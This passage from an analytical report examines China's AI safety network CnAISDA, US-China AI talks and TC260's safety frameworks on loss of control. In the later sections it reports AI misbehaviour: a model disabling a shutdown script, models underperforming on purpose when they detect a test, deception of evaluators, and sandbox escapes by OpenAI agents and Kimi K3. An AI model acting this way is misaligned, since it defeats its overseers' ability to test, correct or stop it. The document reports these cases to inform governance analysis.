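Unlike the others, CCID has little record in AI safety. It belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support, or represent the development side against the safety specialists. Neither of the two institutes that had bid for the national role, one in Beijing and one in Shanghai, was on the list. Zeng still became one of the network's experts through his post at the Institute of Automation.

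In 2025 outsiders could identify no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA. It used a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. Fu Ying wrote that it had been "established with government support" but did not name the department responsible. An official of the NDRC, the planning agency, later publicly confirmed the government's backing. The NDRC may therefore be the sponsor, but its official could have been confirming another department's support.

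The organization's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety abroad while keeping development first at home. They may be right, but China's 2023 rules on generative AI already pair the two words with development first, so the Chinese name is ordinary official language and the English word order is the more deliberate choice.

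The organisers issued the launch text in both languages, with a similar discrepancy. In English, they proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, an idea that had appeared in the Venice recommendations. In Chinese, they proposed only early warnings about such systems. A threshold is more demanding because someone has to define it and can later be shown to have ignored it. A translator's shortcut could also explain the difference.

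### Inferring the government's motive

Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded that the government probably gave its support mainly because it wanted to take part in global talks. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, but they cite no official decision that states this motive. Much of their case rests on CnAISDA's design. The government backed a body that could speak for China abroad but gave it no authority to test Chinese models or set rules for their developers.

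Rivalry at home could also have produced this design. If leaders had wanted a strong institute but could not choose between Beijing, Shanghai and several ministries, a loose network would have spared them the choice. Geopolitechs leans towards this explanation, citing a lack of unified leadership among the research institutions and a government that had not fully decided on its approach. Singer and his co-authors also think the network let the government avoid choosing among the rivals. Canada, France and India had also chosen networks of existing organisations, so the form is weak evidence of how seriously a government takes catastrophic risk.

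The timing is better evidence for their conclusion. Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since at least the late 2010s, but the bids to create a national institute came only after foreign governments had institutes and were forming a network. The launch also took place at a foreign summit. Both facts are consistent with the government wanting to be represented.

The wish for a seat doesn't fully explain the launch text. By early 2025 governments were losing interest in catastrophic risk. France and India had announced their own bodies that January without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. China could also have left this out and still had its counterpart institute. The organisers wrote about existential risk anyway, probably because Xue, Yao and their colleagues cared about it.

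### What CnAISDA did next

In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted several well-attended panels at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Chinese and foreign experts discussed technical ways for countries to verify one another's claims, and the systemic risks of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. CnAISDA also reissued the safety pledges that Chinese companies had made in December 2024. AI Frontiers wrote that the events usefully exposed many in the audience to new ideas, but that CnAISDA had so far taken little substantive action against global-scale risks.

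CnAISDA has given its members a shared platform, but they did more under their own names, and their technical work did not depend on it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI used the British institute's evaluation software to test Chinese and foreign models for dangerous capabilities, and published the results. Chinese testers could therefore adopt foreign methods without China belonging to the network of institutes.

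### What the state gains

The first benefit is representation. The government declared in 2017 that China would take an active part in governing AI worldwide. It prefers to do so through the United Nations, where it has a permanent seat on the Security Council, but has also wanted a place in smaller meetings that Western countries organise. CnAISDA gives foreign institutes an obvious contact in China. Elmgren and Guest pointed out that before CnAISDA existed, foreigners had to judge for themselves which Chinese organisations had authority. A single contact also makes it easier for the government to influence who speaks for China, although there is no evidence that officials have used CnAISDA to exclude anyone.

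China can also use AI governance to improve its standing with developing countries. At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in the city. He later launched an initiative in New York to spread the use of AI internationally. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Zhou Bo, a research fellow at Fu Ying's centre, described China's international AI cooperation as largely focused on the needs of the Global South, including open-source AI, infrastructure and training. CnAISDA's founders mentioned similar aid alongside existential risk in their launch text.

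The scientists probably contribute less to this aim than to the others. A government that wants data centres and cheap models has little reason to care whether Yao fears human extinction from AI. But the scientists' presence lets Chinese diplomats present these offers as responsible as well as generous. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that the spread of AI was becoming the centre of China's international approach, with frontier safety a secondary priority.

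Talks also provide information about foreign laboratories. No Chinese official has described the scientists' meetings this way, but American officials openly acknowledge the same benefit. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quoted Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the American embassy in Beijing. She wanted talks to continue because they show Americans what China is doing in AI and how, and help them understand its vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials can reason the same way. But they also reportedly fear that their own experts will reveal too much, so this benefit may justify a closely supervised trip but not free exchange.

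Finally, the scientists help Beijing respond to its exclusion from Western groups. Members of the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the Biden administration's network as an attempt to set testing standards among Western countries and leave China out, according to Geopolitechs. China continued to complain under Trump. When a reporter asked in November 2026 about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, China's Foreign Ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive small circles". Such objections are more convincing when China can point to well-known scientists who are ready to cooperate, because foreigners who refuse to meet them then look like the obstacle.

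### The official talks with Washington

American and Chinese officials met in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, but the current dialogue dates from 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed on new talks at their Beijing summit in May. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first exchange in New York that September, during trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry. The ministry expected the follow-up to stay within the trade mechanism, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

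This arrangement does not favour the scientists, because most of them have built their contacts in the science ministry, the foreign ministry and the technical agencies, and the dialogue is now run mainly by economic officials. The scientists may have an indirect route through He Lifeng's allies in the planning agency, since an official there confirmed the backing for CnAISDA, but nobody has shown that they used it.

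Later in September the two leaders met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on the technology. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). The White House promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). Beijing called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)).

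An outsider could easily give the scientists too much credit for the incident channel. On 24 September, the day before the leaders' agreement, China Daily reported proposals by Sun Chenghao, who also works at Fu Ying's centre. He wanted the two governments to name the departments responsible, decide which incidents require notification, and hold regular discussions between officials and technical experts. But Phoenix TV had already reported on 21 September that, according to Bessent, the two sides had agreed on a hotline. Sun's remarks to the newspaper could not have caused the hotline agreement, though scholars at his centre may have suggested something similar to officials earlier in private.

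His more detailed proposals were still open in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked how the text would define an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. Governments need technical advice on such questions. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent also said he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both CnAISDA members, could supply evaluators for this.

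Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said the two sides had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). At the same summit, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

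The two governments had promised an official dialogue separate from the leaders' conversation. In October, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman declined to tell a reporter when it would meet or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the reporter to the department in charge. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that officials would hold the dialogue on 27 November. There is no public confirmation that they did, and no published account of the official dialogue names any of the Chinese safety scientists as a participant.

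Scientists can help prepare negotiators without being named in news reports, so their absence from those reports is weak evidence that they had no role. But the state no longer needs them to keep a channel to Washington open. If official talks continue, the scientists will have to offer technical knowledge that He Lifeng's staff lack to stay useful to the state.

### Who is using whom?

Critics say the state co-opts the scientists, who lend it their reputations while it changes little. Foreign colleagues who hear a Turing Award winner sincerely warn about human extinction may assume that his government shares his concern. On this view, the state gives him a title and a place at international meetings, and in return he avoids embarrassing it, while the companies he worries about continue much as before.

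CnAISDA's first year fits this description fairly well. Its leaders gained prominence but no power to inspect a model. Zeng's case is especially suggestive, because the network included him but left out the institute he had built, so he joined the official effort without bringing in a competing organisation. Officials may not have planned it that way, since admitting his institute would have meant dealing with its Shanghai rival too.

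The opposite view is that the scientists saw what the state wanted and used it to win support for their own goals. Yao and Zhang asked for a national institute months before the government backed one. They tied the request to China's place in the international network, an argument that a diplomat could support without believing in existential risk. Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA's creation a significant victory for these policy entrepreneurs. It gave people with a minority view a recognised position, which they may be able to use in domestic debates that foreigners never see.

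Singer and his co-authors also cite the Politburo's April 2025 study session, which ended with a call for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. The call came two months after the Paris summit and is consistent with growing influence. But Chinese leaders had already asked for a supervision system in July 2024, before CnAISDA existed, so the trend began without it.

The charge also overstates what the state gained. If Beijing hoped that respected scientists would make Washington more trusting, it was soon disappointed. The United States put BAAI, one of CnAISDA's eight members, on its Entity List the month after CnAISDA's launch. But the state risked little. CnAISDA costs almost nothing because it has no staff or budget, and Beijing did not have to restrain any company to create it.

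Both accounts can be true, since officials can support the scientists for diplomatic reasons while the scientists use that support to argue for safety at home. The accounts differ on whether the scientists' standing ever leads the state to make a sacrifice it would otherwise have avoided.

| Evidence to look for | If the state mainly wants credibility | If the scientists are gaining influence | Record so far |
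|---|---|---|---|
| Money and staff | Spending goes on events and travel | The government pays for testers who examine Chinese models | No separate staff or budget visible in 2025 |
| Reaction when foreign interest fades | Officials lose interest too | Support continues | Support continued through July 2025 |
| Texts for Chinese readers | The strongest commitments appear only in English | The same commitments appear in Chinese policy | The launch text was milder in Chinese on one point |
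| Official talks | Diplomats cite the scientists and negotiate without them | Scientists help to define incidents and tests | No scientist named as a participant |
| Costly decisions | Safety advice never delays a valued project | An agency delays a Chinese model after a member finds it dangerous | No publicly known case |

The second row comes closest to a natural experiment. In Paris the American vice president, JD Vance, said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The American institute's director had resigned around the change of president, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the institute's name. Beijing kept supporting CnAISDA after that, although a government that only wanted to join a Western safety club would have had less reason to do so. This counts somewhat in the scientists' favour. But the American retreat also gave China an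 opportunity to lead, so a government interested only in prestige might have done the same.

A decision that hurt the government's other interests would be much stronger evidence, especially if the government kept it quiet. Suppose the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that a leading Chinese model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the Cyberspace Administration then secretly delayed its release. The state would gain no diplomatic credit and would anger a company it wanted to succeed. Researchers would still need to learn of the delay, probably from someone at the company or the laboratory, and rule out that the agency had acted over the model's political content.

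## Have the scientists' warnings changed Chinese rules and plans?

Since 2021, Chinese officials have written about loss of control more often, in more detail and at higher levels of government in public party and government documents on frontier risk. It is harder to show that the scientists caused this, because several other developments in the same years could have had the same effect. There may also be effects that don't appear in these documents, since outsiders may never hear of a model that regulators quietly held back.

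### The record since 2021

The table lists the main texts by date. Its last column shows how far each text goes, regardless of who deserves the credit, using the four kinds of influence described at the beginning: putting a risk on the agenda, supplying the wording of policy, changing a binding rule and changing what developers do.

| Date | Text | Content on extreme risk | Legal force | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
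| September 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's expert committee | AI must always be under human control | Soft law from one ministry | Wording |
| July 2024 | Decision of the party's Third Plenum | "Oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | Directs officials, with no duties for companies | Agenda |
| September 2024 | TC260's framework, version 1.0 | One sentence on AI seizing control | Voluntary | Agenda |
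| December 2024 | Safety pledges by 17 companies | Promises close to those developers made in Seoul | Voluntary | Promised conduct |
| April 2025 | Official report of the Politburo's study session | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Directs officials | Agenda |
| July 2025 | Risk framework of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A process for tracking and managing frontier risks | Voluntary | Conduct, at one laboratory |
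| September 2025 | TC260's framework, version 2.0 | Preventing loss of control becomes a principle | Voluntary | Agenda, and wording for later standards |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents from the CAC, NDRC and MIIT | "Operational loss of control" as a security risk | Official guidelines | Short of a binding rule |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Measures to "forestall loss of control" | Directs officials | Agenda |
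| September 2026 | TC260's framework, version 3.0 | Self-improvement; models that deceive their evaluators | Voluntary | Agenda, and wording for later standards |
| In drafting, September 2026 | National standard on the safety of AI agents | Not yet settled | Mandatory once issued | Binding rule, if issued |

The party leadership's own texts rank highest and contain the least detail. A Third Plenum is a meeting of the Central Committee that sets economic and social policy, normally once every five years. Sheehan found that official commentators disagreed about what the AI clause in the 2024 plenum's decision meant. An explainer issued with the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A later article in People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to the scientists' concerns. Its author called for research into "frontier safety technology"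 and ways to keep large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

In DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 study session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that Chinese leaders had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented". The official report also had a whole paragraph on safety, where such documents usually have only a sentence or two. But Xi didn't name any specific technology or scenario, and Wagner and Zhou thought he had given existing policy more emphasis without changing its direction.

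Xi was more specific in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. In the English text that MIRI quotes, he asked for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI that is always under human control. Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. He had raised the danger in January, but at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Arcesati was not sure that he meant what foreign safety researchers mean, which is systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, leaned towards a wider idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power.

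### What the law requires

TC260's three frameworks contain the most detail on frontier risk, but none is law. DataGuidance's *China* points out that version 1.0 is neither a regulation nor a national standard. The CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document" in its announcement (translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*).

Version 3.0 has the same status. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that TC260 now asks developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to observe the checks. The binding duties are in the 2023 measures on generative AI services. A company that offers such a service to the public may have to pass a security assessment and file the service before launch, and regulators can inspect its training data and algorithms. Zhao's account of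 these measures mentions no duty to test whether a model could resist shutdown.

Companies may take the frameworks more seriously than the word "voluntary" suggests. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng called version 3.0 a ruler that regulators can measure companies with, although nobody has to follow it. A developer that depends on the CAC's approval has good reason to care how regulators judge it against the framework.

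TC260 can also turn guidance into standards quickly. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. But the authorities chose which parts to finish first. The standards in effect by October 2025 dealt with labelling AI-generated content, which suits a regulator that mainly oversees online information.

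Loss of control may first enter binding law through rules on AI agents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes a policy from May 2026. Under the policy, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The policy lists "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, so it may be aimed mostly at agents that delete the wrong files or spend someone's money, and less at a system that nobody can stop.

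In July 2026 TC260 followed with a practice guide on deploying agents, and on 18 September it asked for comments on another on developing them. Neither is mandatory. By then the authorities had begun drafting a national standard on agent safety that companies would have to obey. Brian Tse told reporters the standard would be the first of its kind in the world, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

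### What developers promised and did

The December 2024 pledges resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that developers from several countries made at the Seoul summit that May. Zhipu AI was the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. The industry alliance that CAICT leads then produced the December pledges as a domestic version.

At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, CAICT presented a revised text together with Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID. The revision added passages on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks, and a promise to hold signatories to their commitments through disclosure, testing and verification, according to Secrss (2025). DeepSeek had signed the first version but not this one. Its absence was conspicuous, according to AI Frontiers, because DeepSeek was then the Chinese developer best known abroad.

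AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy everywhere, and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. A count by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, is consistent with this. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies for keeping the risks of their most capable models at an acceptable level. They include Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. A company might run careful tests without publishing anything, but CAICT promised disclosure, and a regulator or a foreign scientist cannot rely on tests that nobody outside the company has seen.

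The Shanghai AI Laboratory has done more than the companies. The framework it published with Concordia AI in July 2025 sets out how developers should monitor and manage frontier risks, and the two organisations based their tests of Chinese and foreign models on it. Until then, Chinese institutions had done little work on strategic deception by AI or on the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said the laboratory's choice of risks and its methods had moved closer to those of American and British evaluators.

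This is the clearest change of conduct in the record, but it can be explained without Zhou Bowen or Tse influencing anyone outside their own organisations. Zhou runs the laboratory and Tse runs Concordia AI, so they could decide what each would do. Their framework does not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek, whose models far more people use.

### One passage in three versions

The most promising place to look for the scientists' influence on official documents is the passage on loss of control in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). Loss of control is the last of the framework's 26 risks and is listed under ethics. According to the official English text, AI might acquire outside resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The Chinese original is more tentative. China Media Project's *Responding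 to AI Risks* (2024) translates it as saying "it is not ruled out" that AI could do these things.

The drafters offered little protection against such a large danger. The only technical measure they prescribed for it was efficient emergency controls for AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and public safety. They prescribed the same measure for AI's effects on the traditional social order. They did not ask anyone to test models for the five behaviours.

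The red lines from the scientists' Beijing meeting were six months old by then. Two of TC260's five behaviours match the red lines, which ruled out unapproved self-replication and undue power seeking. TC260's passage adds self-awareness but omits self-improvement and deception of regulators, both of which the red lines prohibited. TC260 covered weapons and cyberattacks elsewhere, as misuse by people. The signatories wanted to forbid certain conduct, whereas TC260 recorded that it might happen.

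Another clause in version 1.0 looks more like one of the scientists' requests. TC260 proposed that China register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems for particular industries. The first request in the Oxford statement had been to register models above a set capability. Version 1.0 does not include the scientists' other distinctive demands, such as spending a third of research budgets on safety and making developers prove that a model is safe.

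Version 2.0 of the framework expands the passage, saying that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquire resources and seek power. It also makes preventing loss of control a governing principle. A new appendix says people should keep "the final decision-making authority" and suggests circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations.

TC260 added self-improvement and deception to its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in version 3.0 (2026). In the preface, the drafters write that AI already shows signs of repeatedly improving itself, and ask whether its speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. They list models that deceive evaluators, hide their true abilities and refuse users' instructions. They also call for research into common rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, and the principles in version 1.0 had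 no equivalent clause.

By September 2026, official guidance covered all the behaviours in the scientists' red lines on copying, self-improvement, power seeking and deception. This may suggest that the scientists persuaded officials in stages.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

Researchers use process tracing to check a causal claim about a single case. They work out what evidence each rival explanation predicts, then look for it. Evidence is most useful when only one explanation predicts it, which would be true of a marked-up draft in Xue's handwriting. An official speech about human control would be less useful because every explanation in the table predicts it.

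| Explanation | What should be there if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' advice | Their specific requests appear in policy, and they or their institutions help with drafting | Officials used the same ideas before the scientists did |
| A wish for diplomatic standing | English editions, launches at international events, diplomats who cite the texts | Officials go on to build domestic standards from them |
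| Chinese models nearing the frontier | Concern grows as Chinese models improve | Concern appears while Chinese models are still well behind |
| AI incidents, and foreign models able to mount cyberattacks | Officials cite particular events, and new passages follow soon after them | The passage is older than the events |
| Regulators seeking wider powers | The CAC takes on new technologies and turns guidance into rules it can enforce | The CAC hands the new field to others |

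These explanations can all be partly right. An incident may persuade officials to act, and scientists may then tell them what to write. The explanations conflict more for some versions of the passage than for others, so each version needs a separate check.

### Who held the pen?

The question would be easy to answer if Yao or Xue were known to have drafted the passage, but version 1.0 names no drafters. Version 2.0 was prepared under the CAC's guidance, and Sheehan and Singer describe its acknowledgements page as a list of government-linked technical bodies, laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, TC260 again brought together specialist bodies, research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance.

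TC260's January 2026 draft guide on the secure use of AI gives a better idea of who writes such documents. It names 51 main drafters, none of whom is among the seven people introduced at the start. The organisations involved include government institutes, two state banks, the national computer emergency centre, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi. They also include the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, which is probably the registered name of Zhou's laboratory.

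The laboratory is also linked to the regulator through one of its researchers, Wang Yingchun, who published a commentary on the CAC's website after version 2.0 appeared. China Daily (2025) reported that he called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" in the logic of governance. The commentary does not show that Wang helped to write version 2.0, but the CAC evidently regards the laboratory's staff as able to speak for its policy.

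No known drafter of any version signed the Beijing red lines, although institutions close to the signatories take part in TC260's work. The absence of famous names is only weak evidence that the signatories had no influence, because a Turing laureate is unlikely to attend meetings about a practice guide and could pass on his views through a junior colleague or a memo.

### What the dates rule out

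The passage of September 2024 has several possible sources besides the Beijing statement of March 2024, and all but the last of these are older than that statement:

- In 2021 Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and their co-authors had written about uncontrollable consciousness in AI and about systems that improve themselves repeatedly.
- In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse", and that people must be able to press a stop button. The scientists first met at Oxford three months later.
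- In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos about red lines that AI must not cross, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).
- In February 2024 TC260 itself encouraged companies to consider long-term risks, including deception and self-improvement.
- By May 2024 researchers at Tianjin University had built a benchmark that tests models for "self-awareness" and "power-seeking", which Concordia AI also describes.

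The Oxford statement may have influenced Li's remark, since its signatories had already written of red lines, but the Beijing statement, which came later, can't have. Even the Oxford statement may not have, because Chinese officials talk of red lines for many purposes, including protecting farmland. TC260's February 2024 guidance is stronger evidence against the idea that the Beijing statement introduced the committee to these risks, because it shows that the committee already knew about deception and self-improvement. The committee then left both out of the framework it published six months after the scientists had drawn red lines around them.

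The 2024 passage most closely resembles Chinese texts. Self-awareness appears in the 2021 paper and the Tianjin benchmark but not in the red lines. The "leap" that TC260 added in 2025 also resembles the intelligence explosion that Gao and his co-authors had described. If scientists did supply the idea, they probably did so through domestic research and contacts, and the joint statements with foreigners may have added prestige to something the drafters already knew. This is an inference from similar content, and the drafters could also have read foreign research directly.

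Two of the rival explanations cannot account for version 1.0. Chinese models were not yet close enough to the frontier to alarm anybody, since DeepSeek's best-known releases came later, in December 2024 and January 2025. The incidents that TC260 later described had not happened yet.

The wish for diplomatic standing is a better explanation. TC260 wrote that it produced version 1.0 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi's 2023 foreign-policy proposal. It also published an English edition, which words the passage on loss of control more firmly than the Chinese. An expert quoted by China Daily praised version 2.0 for bringing China further into line with international norms. The day after version 3.0 was released, the Foreign Ministry cited it when journalists asked about American warnings of catastrophe (ETV Bharat has the exchange).

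Sheehan and Singer still think that version 2.0 is mainly for domestic use, and the evidence better supports their view. The CAC released it at China's Cybersecurity Week rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different initiative. TC260 has also used the frameworks to plan domestic standards, which it would have no reason to do if they were meant only for foreign readers.

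Regulators' ambitions explain why the framework exists. Geopolitechs observed in 2025 that the CAC had not hurried to issue new binding rules on AI after those on generative AI, and was maintaining its influence through TC260's annual updates. The same motive could explain why it moved into AI agents, although it shared the policy of May 2026 with two other agencies. But an official who wants more authority has no obvious need for the 2024 passage's sentence about self-aware machines. Someone with technical knowledge must have proposed that sentence or copied it from somewhere, so the passage most likely came from experts of some kind, though nothing ties it to the seven people in particular.

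### Incidents changed the later versions

The explanations apply differently to the 2026 texts. In a box in version 3.0, TC260 gives its own reasons for worrying about models that act unexpectedly. Citing industry reports, it describes a model that disabled a shutdown script to continue its task, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and a model that broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real systems outside to improve its score.

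The last example fits an event in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got round a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, asked for particular vigilance about models that escape sandboxes and attack outside systems. TC260 published version 3.0 two weeks later, the day after the state security minister warned in an official outlet about American models' cyberattack capabilities.

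This is the best-documented link in the record. The incidents came shortly before the drafters responded, and the drafters themselves name them as the cause. The scientists may have played a smaller part by helping officials understand what such incidents meant. In June 2025, for instance, Yao told Chinese readers about a model that resisted shutdown, but officials could have read the same reports without him.

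Incidents cannot be the whole explanation either, because the CAC and two other agencies had named operational loss of control in May 2026, before these break-ins. In DigiChina's collection on the Shanghai speech, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers thought the safety of the underlying models was a distant concern and regulated applications instead. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she argues, China has more reason to show that it shares foreign concerns. The timing fits her explanation, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference where Xi spoke. It would fit the scientists' influence equally well, because they had been warning for years and by then had more evidence to cite.

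### Why similar words prove so little

Xue's committee and Xi's initiative both use the phrase "under human control", but by March 2024 the foreign minister and a vice minister of science had also used it in public. With so many people using the phrase, the shared wording doesn't show where it came from, because anyone who used it early would seem to have influenced everyone who used it later.

The references to monitoring, warning and response in the April 2025 study session are also weak evidence of the scientists' influence. Singer linked them to the scientists' cause, and the scientists had proposed early-warning thresholds in Venice seven months earlier. But Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in the 2021 norms and in the government's national emergency plan, which officials had revised in February 2025. The Chinese state already uses these terms for floods and epidemics, so a speechwriter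 would have used them anyway.

A less common expression provides better evidence. In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 divided AI's dangers into those inherent in the technology and those that come from its applications. In version 2.0 it added a third group, derivative or secondary risks, which covers effects on society such as job losses. Ten months later, Xi warned in Shanghai about AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), and in September a Foreign Ministry spokesman also used the two terms together. Officials had used each word before in other fields, but whoever wrote the speech probably knew the framework.

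TC260 also borrowed from Xi, repeating his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word in version 3.0. Because ideas moved in both directions, it is hard to tell who influenced whom. If the experts behind version 2.0 supplied two words of Xi's speech, they did achieve the second kind of influence, but they came from dozens of organisations and included engineers at Huawei.

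The 2021 norms are the one case where the scientists and scholars certainly influenced official wording, because Xue's committee wrote them. But the norms were weak, and only one ministry backed them. They also came two years before the first IDAIS meeting, so the joint statements with foreign scientists played no part in them.

### Two readings of the same record

An optimist would point to the government's growing attention to loss of control. In 2021, human control was one of six norms in a document from a single ministry. Five years later, the country's leader had spoken publicly about loss of control, and three agencies had told developers to guard against it in agents. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Singer thought in April 2025 that the safety movement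 was still a minority in Chinese policy circles but was gaining meaningful influence. Sheehan and Singer add that China is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. On this view, the scientists made a strange idea respectable, which gave officials a way to make sense of the incidents of 2026.

A sceptic would ask what the warnings have made any company give up. Geopolitechs reported in 2025 that Chinese academics were debating AI governance intensely, but that much of the debate seemed to have limited influence on policy. Helen Toner was struck by how little the leadership's message in April 2025 had changed since 2018, despite the changes in the technology. Version 3.0 still explicitly makes innovation the first priority. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* says that Chinese policymakers generally regard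 AI as powerful but governable. The scientists, by contrast, think nobody yet knows how to control a system more intelligent than people. The sceptic can add that labelling rules took effect within a year of version 1.0, while the sentence about AI seizing control produced no rule in that time.

The optimist is right that the agenda has changed, and the strong evidence for this no longer depends on texts written for foreigners. The scientists probably contributed, since they and their colleagues were almost alone in China in discussing these risks before 2023, but nobody can say how large their part was. The sceptic is right about binding rules and, except at the Shanghai laboratory, about developers' conduct. The sceptic goes too far only in treating guidance as worthless, since the CAC has based rules on guidance before.

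The national standard on agents could partly settle whether the scientists' warnings have changed Chinese rules. Standards committees publish drafts for comment, so outsiders will be able to compare successive drafts. If the final text requires developers to test whether an agent resists shutdown or deceives its evaluators, companies will for the first time have to address loss of control before they can sell a product.

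## What happens when safety conflicts with growth, open models or political control?

When the scientists and the state want the same thing, the outcome can't show who influenced whom. If Yao asks for an early-warning system and the government builds one, it might have done so without him. A conflict is more informative because one side has to give something up. If officials accept slower growth or looser political control after scientists ask them to, the scientists probably had some influence. If officials refuse, what the scientists say next is evidence of how independent they are, as long as they are free enough to say it. Four disputes since 2023 come close to providing this kind of evidence.

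### The generative AI rules of 2023

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The final version, which came out in July and took effect in August, was much easier for companies to obey.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models not offered to the public | No express exemption | Exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
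| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Banned content that a model produces | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of their own; other laws apply |

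Sheehan had called the demand for true and accurate output a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots, which regularly make up facts. Chinese lawyers and companies complained about the same clause during the comment period. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final text, including the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry. But the CAC kept the draft's political rules, which require content to reflect core socialist values and forbid anything that could undermine state power.

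About three weeks before the draft appeared, Zeng and Huang signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, but neither the CAC's draft nor its final rules limited a model's abilities. A new exemption in the final rules let a Chinese company train a model of any size without filing it, provided the public could not use it. This conflicted with the request Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng made at Oxford that October that developers satisfy regulators while a model was still in training.

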